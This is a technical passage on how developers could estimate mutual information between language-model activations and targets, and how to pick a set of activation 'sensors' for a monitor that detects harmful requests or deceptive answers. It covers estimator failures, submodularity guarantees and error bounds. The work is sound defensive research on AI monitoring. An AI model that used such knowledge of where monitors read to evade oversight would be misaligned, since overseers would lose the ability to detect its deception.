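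$$I(X;Y) \approx \int_0^{T} \frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s(x_t,t \mid y) - s(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2\,dt.$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy value at time $t$, $s$ is the score, and $g(t)$ sets how fast the noise increases. This method has no ceiling either, and it doesn't assume a particular form of dependence. But the network has to learn the whole distribution of $x$, including the parts unrelated to $y$. Subtracting one learned score from the other cancels only the errors they share. If $x$ and $y$ are independent, any difference between the learned scores makes the estimate positive.

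Foresti and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the number of samples this method needs grows only linearly with the length of $x$, and more slowly than linearly with the information. The main condition is that the score does not change too steeply, which fails when $y$ almost determines some part of $x$. In practice, the calculation also has to start at a small positive noise level, and the information lost below that level can be large. In the example with a correlation of 0.999999, adding noise with a standard deviation 3% of that of $x$ cuts the information from 9.5 to 5.1 bits. A developer comparing a few neurons with a whole layer should add the noise to the neurons and use the layer as $y$, because the shorter vector's distribution is easier to learn.

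Another approach keeps the classifiers but gives them easier tasks. The developer creates a series of datasets that change gradually from true pairs to shuffled ones, trains a classifier to tell each dataset from the next, and adds up the log-ratios. The gap between true and shuffled pairs may be 120 bits, but with enough intermediate datasets each step can be only a bit or two. This requires constructing suitable intermediate datasets and training many more classifiers, or one classifier that covers all the steps.

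Sliced mutual information, introduced by Goldfeld and Greenewald in 2021, reduces the problem to single numbers. It projects $x$ and $y$ onto random directions $\theta$ and $\phi$, measures the information between the two projections, and averages over many choices of direction:

$$SI(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\phi}\big[I(\theta^\top X;\,\phi^\top Y)\big].$$

Sliced mutual information is the average mutual information between random one-dimensional projections of the two vectors. Each projection is an easy case for the Kraskov estimator, and the average is zero exactly when the vectors are independent. But it is a different quantity from mutual information and can fall as mutual information rises. One Gaussian pair with a correlation of 0.9 has 1.2 bits by either measure. With ten such pairs, the mutual information is 12 bits and the sliced version is about 0.07 bits. With a hundred pairs,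 they are 120 and 0.006 bits, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space rarely pick out the same pairs. Sliced scores are therefore unsuitable for comparing sensors of different sizes. A variant uses the most informative directions instead of random ones, but the developer then has to find those directions and test them on separate data, as with a probe.

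## When a high-dimensional estimate can be trusted, and how to check it

Without assumptions about the data, no estimator can guarantee that mutual information is large, but an estimate can still be accurate if the data are simple enough. The best-supported assumption is that only a few underlying variables connect the two vectors. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the number of these variables, called the latent dimension, matters far more than the length of the vectors, and they give a procedure for detecting when an estimate has failed.

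### Ten shared variables or five hundred

Their main test uses artificial data with known mutual information. They draw ten pairs of correlated Gaussian numbers, which share 4 bits in total. A fixed random neural network turns the ten numbers on the $x$ side into a vector of 500 numbers, and a different random network does the same on the $y$ side. The networks lose almost none of the information, so the vectors still share 4 bits. With only 256 samples, InfoNCE and the procedure below gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. The Kraskov nearest-neighbour estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, and it did not approach 4 even with 16,384 samples.

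Abdelaleem and colleagues then spread the same 4 bits over more latent dimensions, keeping the vectors at 500 numbers.

| Latent dimensions | Information per pair | Correlation per pair | InfoNCE estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.4 bits | 0.65 | About 4 bits from a few hundred samples |
| 100 | 0.04 bits | 0.23 | Only part of the 4 bits with about 100,000 samples |
| 500 | 0.008 bits | 0.11 | Far below 4 bits with about 100,000 samples |

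Because the total is fixed, adding latent dimensions also makes each one fainter. A rough calculation for Gaussian variables shows how the two effects combine. Suppose $K$ pairs share $I$ bits equally. For weak correlations, information grows with the square of the correlation, so $\rho^2$ is proportional to $I/K$. In $N$ samples of $K$-dimensional data, chance alone produces correlations of up to roughly $\sqrt{K/N}$. The real correlations stand out only if $\rho^2$ is larger than about $K/N$, which requires

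$$N \gtrsim \frac{K^2}{I},$$

up to a constant factor. At a fixed 4 bits, going from 10 to 100 latent dimensions multiplies the required number of samples by about 100, and going to 500 multiplies it by about 2,500. The length of the observed vectors does not appear in the formula.

This is the number of samples at which the estimate first rises above zero, and an accurate estimate needs more. The formula also leaves out the samples needed to learn how the latent variables map to the long vectors. Even so, the estimates in the random-network tests began to rise at roughly the predicted sample sizes.

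The limits of the estimators still apply when the true mutual information is high, even though the formula might suggest that more information always makes estimation easier. When Abdelaleem and colleagues raised the true value to 8 bits with ten latent dimensions, InfoNCE stopped near its ceiling of 7 bits and SMILE gave estimates that were far too high on large datasets. A modified SMILE stayed accurate. Its critic represents each input by a short random vector instead of a fixed one, with a penalty for departing from a standard Gaussian distribution, which makes individual samples harder to memorise.

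### Tests on images

Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested estimation on pairs of handwritten-digit images. One image in each pair was a digit, randomly rotated and resized. The other was a different example of the same digit, overlaid with noise. Each image had 784 pixels, but the two had only the digit's identity in common, so they shared at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, or somewhat less if the noise hid some digits completely. The estimate from 16,384 pairs was 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. About 512 pairs were enough to show that the mutual information was above zero, but an accurate estimate took several thousand.

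Colour photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, were harder, and the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues then passed the photographs through a pretrained image network and trained only the critic on its output. The estimates levelled off quickly, at about 3 bits for a dataset with ten classes and 4 bits for one with a hundred. A language model's activations resemble this second case, since the model has already processed the text. The comparison is encouraging for information that training has made easy to extract, such as the topic of a prompt, but it is weaker evidence about information that training did not reward the model for making easy to extract.

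### The procedure

1. The developer starts with InfoNCE and a separable critic, whose two short vectors are called embeddings. If the estimate comes close to the logarithm of the batch size, or SMILE gives a very different value, the modified SMILE is the better choice.
2. The developer trains the critic and computes the information on both the training pairs and a held-out test set after each epoch (one pass through the data). The estimate is the *training* value at the epoch where the *test* value peaks.
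3. Starting from an embedding of one number, the developer enlarges the embedding until the estimate levels off.
4. The developer splits the data into $\gamma$ equal subsets with no overlap, for every $\gamma$ from 1 to 10, and repeats the estimate on each subset.
5. To check for curvature, the developer fits $a_2\gamma^2 + a_1\gamma + a_0$ to the estimates, giving each subset a weight of $1/\gamma$. If $|a_2/a_1|$ is above 0.1, the developer drops the largest $\gamma$ and fits again. If only values up to $\gamma = 5$ are left, the result is "estimation unreliable".
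6. Otherwise, the developer fits a straight line and extends it to $\gamma = 0$, which stands for unlimited data. The value there is the final estimate, and the fit also gives its error bars. The points should scatter evenly around the line.

Step 2 is an exception to the rule for label scores, which counts only held-out data. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that a critic fits its training data better than new data, so the test value is too low on average. If the critic at the peak is close to ideal, the training value should be close to the true mutual information. In their experiments, the training value never exceeded the true value by a significant amount. But it is not a lower bound, and a developer cannot directly observe how close the critic is to ideal.

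The extrapolation in step 6 works because the bias of many estimators is proportional to $1/N$. A subset has $N/\gamma$ samples, so its bias is proportional to $\gamma$. For example, with 1,000 samples of two independent vectors of 20 Gaussian numbers each, the mutual information computed from estimated covariances is about 0.2 nats on the full data, 0.4 on halves and 0.6 on thirds. A straight line through these points reaches roughly zero at $\gamma = 0$, which is the correct value. If the trend is curved, higher powers of $1/N$ also matter, and there is no good reason to trust any particular curve.

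Small datasets can also bend the line by limiting the batch size. A tenth of 256 samples is a batch of at most about 25, which lowers InfoNCE's ceiling from 7 bits to 4.6.

The computation is modest for a single pair of sensors. On the digit images, trying every embedding size took about 100 seconds on a graphics processor for one value of $\gamma$. Each further value takes about as long, so all ten take about 17 minutes. But a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers at each token position. Comparing all the pairs at one position would take nearly six days on one processor, even if the longer vectors took no longer to process.

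### What a straight line can miss

A straight line shows that the estimates are approaching a stable value, but that value may be wrong. One of Abdelaleem and colleagues' benchmark tasks uses three-dimensional vectors twisted into spirals, with a mutual information of 1.02 nats. A critic with 16 units per hidden layer gave an estimate of 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, which passed the curvature check. Widening the layers to 256 units raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05 nats. A developer should therefore vary the size of the whole critic as well as the length of its embedding.

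The same thing happened with f-DIME, another neural estimator, on the 500-dimensional test. With 16,384 samples the trend was straight, but the estimate was 3.51 ± 0.06 bits instead of 4. With 256 samples it was 1.14 ± 0.15 bits. That estimate also passed the curvature check, although the line ran above the points for large $\gamma$, which is why step 6 includes checking the scatter. Even InfoNCE, which did well with 256 samples, gave 3.7 ± 0.1 bits with 16,384. The error bars describe how well the line fits, and the true value can lie well outside them.

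These errors were visible only because the researchers knew the true value. A developer can arrange something similar with real activations by pairing prompts according to a known rule. Suppose there are ten clearly different topics, equally common, and many prompts on each. The developer reads one sensor on one prompt and the other sensor on a different prompt, chosen so that the topics match in 80% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, the second topic is equally likely to be any of the other nine. The two topics then share

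$$\log_2 10 - 0.722 - 0.2\log_2 9 \approx 1.97 \text{ bits},$$

where 0.722 bits is the uncertainty about whether the topics match. If each reading identifies its topic, the two readings also share 1.97 bits. An estimator that gets this wrong is not fit for comparing the two sensors. One that gets it right has shown only that it can find a small amount of information carried by a single ten-valued variable.

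### No estimator wins everywhere

Foresti and colleagues use the same idea in a much larger benchmark. Half of it starts from simple variables with a known dependence, such as correlated Gaussian or heavy-tailed ones, and transforms each side separately, sometimes with a trained neural network. The transformations are invertible, so they do not change the mutual information. The other half starts from real images and controls how they are paired. For example, it matches images by class, or sets the brightness of two images to a pair of correlated numbers. The data can then be as complicated as real photographs while the true mutual information is still known.

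They compared three families of estimators and found that each of them won in some settings.

| Family | Where it did well | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour (Kraskov and a related method) | Vectors of one to three numbers, even with a lot of information | Too slow on raw images and on embeddings of 512 numbers |
| Variational (MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE) | High-dimensional embeddings that share little information | Large amounts of information, and raw colour photographs |
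| Generative (two versions of the diffusion method MINDE) | Large amounts of information in up to 64 dimensions | Small samples, and embeddings of 512 numbers |

The test most relevant to monitoring replaced colour photographs with the internal vectors of a trained image network. Pairing the photographs by class gave pairs of vectors with between 0 and 2.3 nats of mutual information. With vectors of 512 numbers, all three variational estimators came within 0.05 nats of the true value, while both versions of MINDE were too unstable to give a result. A variational critic only has to model what the two vectors share, whereas MINDE also has to model the rest. The result favours variational estimators for activations, although a residual stream of 4,096 numbers is eight times longer, and the paired vectors in the test shared only a class.

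Generative estimators can reach values that variational ones cannot. With 64-dimensional vectors, 100,000 samples and a true value of 128 nats, the better version of MINDE recovered about 100 nats from correlated Gaussian data. But it recovered only 50 when Foresti and colleagues transformed each coordinate to have a uniform distribution, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. A developer who used MINDE to compare layers could therefore end up ranking them by the shape of their activations' distributions rather than by their mutual information.

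MINDE did much worse in a 500-dimensional test by Abdelaleem and colleagues. With 16,384 samples, its two versions gave 131 and 412 bits instead of the correct 4. The results are compatible, since Foresti and colleagues had six times as many samples and about an eighth as many dimensions. In both experiments, the method needed a lot of data per dimension. Foresti and colleagues also found that generative estimators tend to overestimate when samples are scarce.

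### Whether activations are low-dimensional enough

Researchers have mostly measured a related property of activations, their intrinsic dimension. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines it as the fewest dimensions needed to describe the data with minimal loss of information. For example, if vectors of 4,096 numbers all lie on a curved sheet, their intrinsic dimension is 2.

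The usual estimators compare distances between neighbours. In $k$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^k$, so for large $k$ a point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. If $\mu_i$ is the ratio of these two distances for point $i$, and there are $n$ points, the estimator called TwoNN gives

$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

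If the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, the estimate is about 20 dimensions.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied TwoNN and a similar estimator to six language models. In all six, the estimated dimension rose from a moderate value to a peak in the middle layers. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) also found that the estimated dimension rose, especially in the early layers, in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. It used the last token's vector from 10,000 prompts.

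Such measurements cannot establish that activations are low-dimensional. Schulte and Rügamer show that the estimators fall far below the truth when the true dimension is high, so a high-dimensional dataset would also produce a low estimate. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality*, cite an older observation that estimates from datasets of realistic size often level off at about 6 or 7. They also found that noise can push estimates too high, towards the full length of the vector.

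Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the pattern across layers is meaningless. Each layer of a typical network can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so it cannot increase the intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates rise. The argument is less convincing for the last token of a language model. Its vector also draws on earlier positions in the layer below, so both its information and its dimension can rise. Strictly, the dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prompts of a given length. But an estimator with 10,000 samples depends on how many directions the data seem to fill at the typical distance between samples.

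Intrinsic dimension is also an imperfect substitute for latent dimension, because it counts everything that varies within one vector rather than only what connects the two vectors. In the digit images, handwriting, rotation, size and noise all add to the intrinsic dimension, but only the identity of the digit connects the images in a pair. If a developer could measure intrinsic dimension reliably, a low value in either vector would generally mean a low latent dimension too, but a high value would leave open whether the latent dimension is low or high.

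Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what the developer compares. If the target is a label or a handful of categories, only a few variables can connect it to any sensor. The condition is much less likely to hold when comparing layer 14 with layer 20, because most of what varies in the residual stream at layer 14 probably still varies at layer 20. The latent dimension could then be nearly as high as the intrinsic dimension of the stream. The vector score has a similar problem, because many of the unread activations overlap with the sensors.

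Gulati and colleagues propose measuring the latent dimension directly, by finding the embedding size at which the information estimate stops rising. An ordinary separable critic, which takes the dot product of two embeddings, makes this number too large because a dot product needs extra coordinates to represent a curved relationship. With this critic, the estimate levelled off at five dimensions for four pairs of Gaussian variables, and the overshoot was much larger for data with several clusters and a single latent dimension. When they replaced the dot product with a small neural network, the estimate levelled off at the correct number in both cases.

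The developer can avoid testing every embedding size by training one critic with a large embedding. The covariances between the two embeddings form a matrix whose singular values measure how strongly the embeddings vary together along each direction. If $s_i$ is the share of the $i$-th singular value in their sum, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

The method returns exactly 4 when four singular values are equal and the rest are zero. About 1,000 samples were enough in two artificial tests with 500-dimensional vectors. Both the method and the mutual information estimate fail when each dimension carries too little information to detect with the available samples. A low result is therefore reassuring only if it stays the same as the developer adds data.

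### Compressing activations first

If the activations are too complicated, a developer can simplify them before estimating mutual information. Foresti and colleagues found that this helps even neural estimators, which could in principle learn to simplify the data themselves. The variational estimators failed completely on raw colour photographs but were nearly perfect on the vectors the image network produced from them. When the network compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, even the Kraskov estimator came within 0.01 nats of the true value.

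The compression has to keep the information that the two vectors share. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested LMI, which they describe as compressing each vector independently. On their 500-dimensional test, where the true value was 4 bits, LMI estimated 0.65 bits from 256 samples and 1.6 bits from 16,384.

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, took compression much further, reducing each set of activations to a single code. They wanted to know how far ahead a model's processing of a prompt prepares for the tokens it will write. An encoder network turns the activations into a short vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list. The code is that entry's position in the list. A decoder tries to reconstruct the activations from the entry, and the encoder, decoder and list are trained together. In a task that required the model to find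 a path through a graph, a prompt produced 591,360 activation values on average. The encoder reduced these to one of 256 codes, and a second encoder reduced the 768 values in a later token's final layer to one of 64.

With so few codes, mutual information is easy to estimate by counting how often each pair of codes occurs. The estimate is slightly too high, by about

$$\frac{(K_X-1)(K_Y-1)}{2N\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

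for lists of $K_X$ and $K_Y$ codes. With 256 and 64 codes, this is 0.12 bits for 100,000 samples and 0.01 bits for a million. (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give the bias the opposite sign in an appendix. Their suggested correction would double the error, though it hardly matters with samples as large as theirs.)

Apart from this counting error, compression can only lower the value. If $Z_A$ is computed from the activations $G_A$ alone, and $Z_B$ from $G_B$ alone, the data processing inequality gives

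$$I(Z_A;Z_B) \le I(G_A;G_B).$$

Mutual information measured after encoding cannot exceed the original value, however good the encoder is. An ideal encoder would keep everything the two sides share, making the two values equal. Using a list of 64 codes also limits the result to 6 bits. For these reasons, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret only relative values.

Estimates made from compressed data can be trusted to rank sensors only if compression removes about the same amount of information from each. Suppose sensor A shares 3 bits with the target vector and sensor B shares 4. If the compressed codes keep 2.5 bits from A and 1 bit from B, the ranking reverses. This can happen when an encoder is trained for reconstruction, because it keeps whatever accounts for most of the variation, which may have little to do with the target. In the path-finding task, the reconstruction error was about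 75% of the length of the original vector, so the codes captured less than half of its squared length and could easily have missed a faint sign of deception.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested whether their codes preserve rankings. They took two variables with 1,024 possible values each and varied how often the two agreed, so they knew the true information. They then assigned real activations to each value, 84,480 numbers for the first variable and 768 for the second, and compressed them. The estimates rose and fell with the true information for every list size they tried. This held even when each value corresponded to 16 unrelated prompts. But every comparison used the same kinds of activations and changed only the strength of the dependence. A developer choosing sensors has to compare different activations, which may lose different amounts of information in compression. The developer could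 check for this by planting the same known dependence in each candidate sensor and seeing whether the codes recover the same number of bits.

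## Choosing several sensors that add to one another

If a developer has room for five sensors and picks the five that each have the highest mutual information with the label, the set may be no better than a single sensor. Suppose that of 1,000 requests, 500 are harmless, 300 concern weapons and 200 concern fraud. Sensors in five neighbouring layers each read high for every weapons request and low for everything else. A sixth sensor reads high only for fraud.

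| Sensors | Information about whether the request is harmful |
| --- | --- |
| One weapons sensor | 0.40 bits |
| The fraud sensor | 0.24 bits |
| All five weapons sensors | 0.40 bits |
| One weapons sensor and the fraud sensor | 1.00 bit |

The top five are the weapons sensors, which miss every fraud request. Pairing one of them with the fraud sensor would have identified every harmful request.

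The useful quantity is therefore a candidate's gain, which is its conditional mutual information with the target given the set $A$ of sensors already chosen:

$$\Delta(X \mid A) = I(X;Y \mid X_A) = I(X_A, X;Y) - I(X_A;Y).$$

Once the monitor reads one weapons sensor, a second weapons sensor has a gain of zero, while the fraud sensor has a gain of 0.60 bits. If the target is a label, a developer can estimate a candidate sensor's gain by training one probe on the sensors already chosen and another on those sensors plus the candidate. The estimate is how much lower the second probe's held-out loss is than the first's.

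### Greedy selection

Trying every set is rarely possible. The grid of 64 layers and positions from the first section contains 7.6 million sets of five. *Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2026) gives the example of choosing 20 sensors from 100, which would take more than $10^{20}$ evaluations. Greedy selection builds up one set instead:

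1. Start with no sensors and score each candidate alone.
2. Add the candidate with the highest score.
3. Recompute the gain of every remaining candidate, given the sensors chosen so far, and add the one with the largest gain.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set has $k$ sensors, or until no remaining gain is clearly above zero.

This takes 310 evaluations for five sensors out of 64, and 1,810 for 20 out of 100.

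For Gaussian variables, the gains follow from determinants of covariance matrices. Suppose the target $Y$ is a graded quantity, such as a rating of how harmful a request is, and that $Y$ and three sensors are jointly Gaussian with variance 1. Their correlations are:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $Y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| $X_2$ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
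| $X_3$ | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 |

Because $Y$ has variance 1, the information in a set $A$ is

$$I(X_A;Y) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det\Sigma_A}{\det\Sigma_{A,Y}},$$

where $\Sigma_A$ is the covariance matrix of the sensors in $A$ and $\Sigma_{A,Y}$ also includes the target. For two variables with correlation $a$, the determinant is $1-a^2$. For three variables with correlations $a$, $b$ and $c$, it is $1 + 2abc - a^2 - b^2 - c^2$.

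| Set | $\det\Sigma_A$ | $\det\Sigma_{A,Y}$ | Information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.51 | 0.486 bits |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0.64 | 0.322 bits |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.208 bits |
| $X_1, X_2$ | 0.36 | 0.182 | 0.492 bits |
| $X_1, X_3$ | 0.8775 | 0.3825 | 0.599 bits |

Greedy selection takes $X_1$ first. $X_2$ mostly repeats $X_1$, so adding it gains only $0.492 - 0.486 = 0.006$ bits, while adding $X_3$ gains 0.113 bits. Greedy selection therefore adds $X_3$, although $X_2$ is the better sensor by itself.

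### The 63% guarantee

Greedy selection never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss the best set. Krause and colleagues proved a limit on how far it can fall short for the vector score, which is the information that instrumented places give about uninstrumented ones. They first showed that deciding whether some set of $k$ sensors reaches a given score is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP.

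Their guarantee depends on diminishing returns. A score is submodular if a sensor never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

$$\Delta(X \mid A) \ge \Delta(X \mid B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B.$$

A score is monotone if adding a sensor never lowers it. In 1978 Nemhauser and colleagues proved that if a score is submodular, monotone and zero for the empty set, then greedily choosing $k$ sensors achieves at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the best possible score for $k$ sensors. This guarantee is 75% for two sensors and 67% for five, and it never falls below $1-1/e$, about 63%.

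For the vector score, the gain of a location $X$ is

$$\Delta(X \mid A) = H(X \mid X_A) - H(X \mid X_{\text{rest}}),$$

where "rest" means all the other locations without sensors. The first term is large when the chosen sensors predict $X$ badly. The second is small when the remaining locations predict $X$ well, which favours central positions. (The highest-entropy rule uses only the first term.) As the chosen set grows, the first term can only fall. The rest shrinks at the same time, so the second term can only rise. The gain therefore never increases, and the vector score is submodular.

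But the vector score is not monotone. It is zero with no sensors, and zero again with a sensor at every location, because nothing remains to predict. Krause and colleagues noticed that the 1978 proof requires the score to rise only for sets of up to $2k$ sensors. They showed that it does, to within a small error $\varepsilon$ per sensor, if the readings include some measurement noise, the covariance varies continuously across space, and the grid of possible locations is fine enough. Greedy selection then scores at least $(1-1/e)(\text{OPT} - k\varepsilon)$, where OPT is the best possible score. This part of the proof does not apply to a network, because a developer cannot make its set of neurons finer like a grid of locations in a room. The developer would have to check that the vector score keeps rising up to $2k$ sensors.

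In *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, Crowley and Esnaola (2024) score a set of sensors by the mutual information between their noisy readings and the state of the whole network, including the places that have sensors. They prove that this score is monotone, meaning it never falls as sensors are added, and submodular if the network's states are jointly Gaussian and each sensor's noise is independent with the same variance. *Submodularity of the expected information gain* extends the result to quantities with infinitely many dimensions. However, with equal noise at every sensor, the entropy of the readings given the true state is the same for every set of $k$ sensors. The best set of $k$ sensors is then the one whose readings have the highest joint entropy, which is the same rule that pushed thermometers to the edges of the room.

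Greedy selection often does much better than the guarantee. When Krause and colleagues chose one to five sensors from 16 locations in the Berkeley laboratory, greedy selection always came within 5% of the best set. Submodularity also limits how much better the best set of $k$ sensors can be than a particular chosen set. The difference is at most the sum of the $k$ largest gains that the remaining candidates would each add to the chosen set on their own. If five chosen sensors provide 0.70 bits of mutual information and no other candidate would add more than 0.02, the best five provide at most 0.80 bits.

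Diminishing returns also save computation. A candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its current gain, so the algorithm can skip any candidate whose earlier gain is below the best updated gain. Krause and colleagues needed about a sixth as many evaluations with this shortcut.

### Why activations break the guarantee

The label score is always monotone, because an ideal observer can ignore an extra reading. But it is not always submodular. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that it is submodular if the sensors are independent of one another given the target. In that case

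$$I(X_A;Y) = H(X_A) - \sum_{i \in A} H(X_i \mid Y),$$

so the gain of a new sensor is $H(X \mid X_A) - H(X \mid Y)$. The first term can only fall as the set grows, and the second does not depend on the set. The 63% guarantee then applies to the label score. Krause and Guestrin also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share, even under this condition, unless P = NP.

Thermometers with separate measurement errors meet the condition if the target includes all the temperatures that affect them. Activations rarely meet it, because the activations of two layers processing the same false answer both also depend on its topic, language and length.

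A short calculation shows how little a yes-or-no label can explain. For any two sensors,

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid Y) \ge I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;Y) \ge I(X_1;X_2) - 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If two sensors share more than 1 bit of information, they cannot be independent given a binary label. Two layers may share hundreds of bits. Even two Gaussian neurons share more than 1 bit if their correlation is above 0.87.

Neurons also depend on one another because they read from and write to the same coordinates of the residual stream. In *Supernodes and Halos*, Cherilyn and Safaai (2026) identified the 1% of neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with the largest estimated effect on the model's loss. They then studied the neurons in the next layer that read mainly from the coordinates to which this 1% writes most strongly. Removing those coordinates changed the reading neurons' activations 1.9 times as much as those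 of randomly chosen neurons. The reading neurons were also more correlated with each other than a control group, but only by 6% on average and 21% in late layers. Shared inputs therefore make these neurons only partly redundant.

Dependence between sensors can raise the information gained by adding a sensor as well as lower it. Suppose a sensor $X_1 = Y + N$ reads the target $Y$ plus noise $N$, where $Y$ and $N$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. $X_1$ provides 0.5 bits of information about $Y$. A second sensor, $X_2$, reads $N$ with an error of variance 0.1. Alone, it provides no information about $Y$, but subtracting its reading from $X_1$ removes most of the noise, so the pair provides 1.79 bits. In a language model, $X_1$ might respond to both deception and the topic of the conversation, and $X_2$ only to the topic. Ranking the sensors individually would put $X_2$ last,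 even though it makes $X_1$ more informative.

The fraud sensor's gain also violates diminishing returns, since it rises from 0.24 to 0.60 bits after a weapons sensor is added to the set. Among harmful requests, the weapons sensor is low exactly when the fraud sensor is high, so the two are not independent given the label. Greedy selection still finds the right pair here.

Greedy selection can fail when a target depends on an exclusive-or, as with the two coins from the first section, which give 0 bits about the target separately and 1 bit together. Suppose the other candidates give 0.01 bits each, and that these add up. Greedy selection of two sensors picks two of these weak candidates, because each coin's gain stays at zero until the other is chosen. It ends with 0.02 bits out of a possible 1, and weaker candidates would make that fraction arbitrarily small. The check based on remaining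 gains fails too, because it would give an upper limit of 0.04 bits if the largest remaining gains were 0.01 each. Skipping candidates whose gains were low when last computed can also miss a sensor that has just become useful.

One remedy is to score all 2,016 pairs of the 64 candidates. Another, which Crowley and colleagues used for sewer monitoring, is to run greedy selection once from every possible first sensor and keep the best result. This finds the pair of coins, because starting from either one makes the other's gain 1 bit. It would not find three coins whose combined parity determines the target, because any two of them still give 0 bits about it. Choosing five sensors from 64 candidates takes about 16,000 evaluations with the restarts, instead of 310 with a single greedy run.

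A monitor that uses a linear probe loses nothing by missing the coins, because a linear probe cannot use that pair. Missing the noise-reading sensor would still matter, because a linear probe can subtract the noise.

Violating the independence condition does not always hurt in practice. Krause and Guestrin tested greedy selection on the Berkeley temperatures with a model that treated the sensors as independent given the average temperatures of overlapping regions. They then added direct links between neighbouring sensors, which broke the condition. Sensors chosen with the new model predicted the regional temperatures slightly better than before, with an error rate below 20%. In a similar test on motorway traffic, greedy selection chose sites in nearly the same places with either model. These tests involved smooth physical quantities, which are unlikely to behave like the coins.

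Scores based on a monitor's decisions can lack diminishing returns even when the sensors are independent given the target. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves this for the expected benefit of acting on the readings. Returns may not diminish because it may take several observations to justify changing the decision. For example, suppose 1% of answers are deceptive, an alarm is worthwhile only above a probability of 50%, and a high reading from either of two sensors multiplies the odds of deception by 20. One high reading raises the probability to 17%, which is too low for an alarm, but two raise it to 80%. The first sensor is informative about deception, but it has no practical value until the developer adds the second.

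### How estimation errors accumulate

In practice, a developer using greedy selection has only estimates of the gains, and a mistake at one step changes which gains they compare at the next. To see how much worse these errors can make the final selection, let $F$ be a monotone submodular score with $F(\varnothing)=0$, and suppose that every estimated gain is within $e$ bits of the true one. Let $A_i$ be the chosen set after $i$ steps.

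1. Adding all $k$ sensors of the best set to $A_i$ would raise the score to at least OPT. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least $\text{OPT} - F(A_i)$. At least one of them therefore has a gain of $(\text{OPT} - F(A_i))/k$ or more.
2. The estimate for the best candidate may be $e$ too low and the estimate for another candidate $e$ too high. The sensor that greedy selection picks may therefore have a true gain up to $2e$ below the best.
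3. Let $D_i = \text{OPT} - F(A_i)$ be the remaining shortfall. After one more step, $D_{i+1} \le (1 - 1/k)D_i + 2e$.
4. Starting from $D_0 = \text{OPT}$, repeating this $k$ times and summing the error terms gives

$$F(A_k) \ge \Big(1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big)\big(\text{OPT} - 2ke\big).$$

With five sensors, an error of up to 0.05 bits and an optimum of 0.9 bits, the guaranteed score is $0.672 \times (0.9 - 0.5) \approx 0.27$ bits. Without errors it would be 0.61 bits, and with an error of 0.09 bits it falls to zero.

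Krause and Guestrin state a slightly weaker version, which subtracts the full $2ke$ after the multiplication. With the same numbers, it guarantees only 0.07 bits. In *Mini-batch Submodular Maximization*, Schwartzman (2024) proves a result with the same factor of $2k$ and expresses the error as a fraction of the optimum.

The 0.27 bits is a worst case, and real results should usually be much better. They would be that low only if errors favoured the wrong sensor by the full 0.1 bits at every step. The guarantee also leaves out what the developer already knows about the chosen sensors. If the best single sensor has 0.6 bits, the first choice has at least 0.5, and adding four more sensors cannot lower that. When Krause and Guestrin used more samples to estimate the gains, the information in the five chosen sensors did not rise significantly. They concluded that their theoretical limits were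 very loose in practice.

On the other hand, $e$ has to cover the largest error among all the comparisons, which is well above a typical one. Choosing five sensors from 64 involves estimating 310 gains. If the errors are normally distributed, $e$ must be about 3.8 standard errors to cover all of them with 95% confidence, so an $e$ of 0.05 bits corresponds to a standard error of about 0.013 bits per gain. Imperfect training adds further error. A probe on five layers has 20,480 weights, so with few labels it may do worse on held-out data than a probe on four, and the estimated gain can be negative.

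Recomputing a gain on a fixed test set gives the same error every time, but new examples can reduce the error. *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) distinguishes fixed errors from errors that change with every evaluation. Changing errors average out after relatively few repeats, so the problem becomes almost as easy as one without noise. For fixed errors, *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) shows that, with other quantities fixed, greedy selection keeps a constant-factor guarantee if the number of examples grows slightly faster than the square of the number of candidates.

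Schwartzman instead draws a new random batch at each step. In his experiments, this worked better than using one small sample throughout. However, the batches came from a very large collection, and each item's contribution to the score was known exactly. A developer with 2,000 labelled test examples could use 400 fresh ones for each of five steps, but the standard errors would be more than twice as large as if every step used all 2,000.

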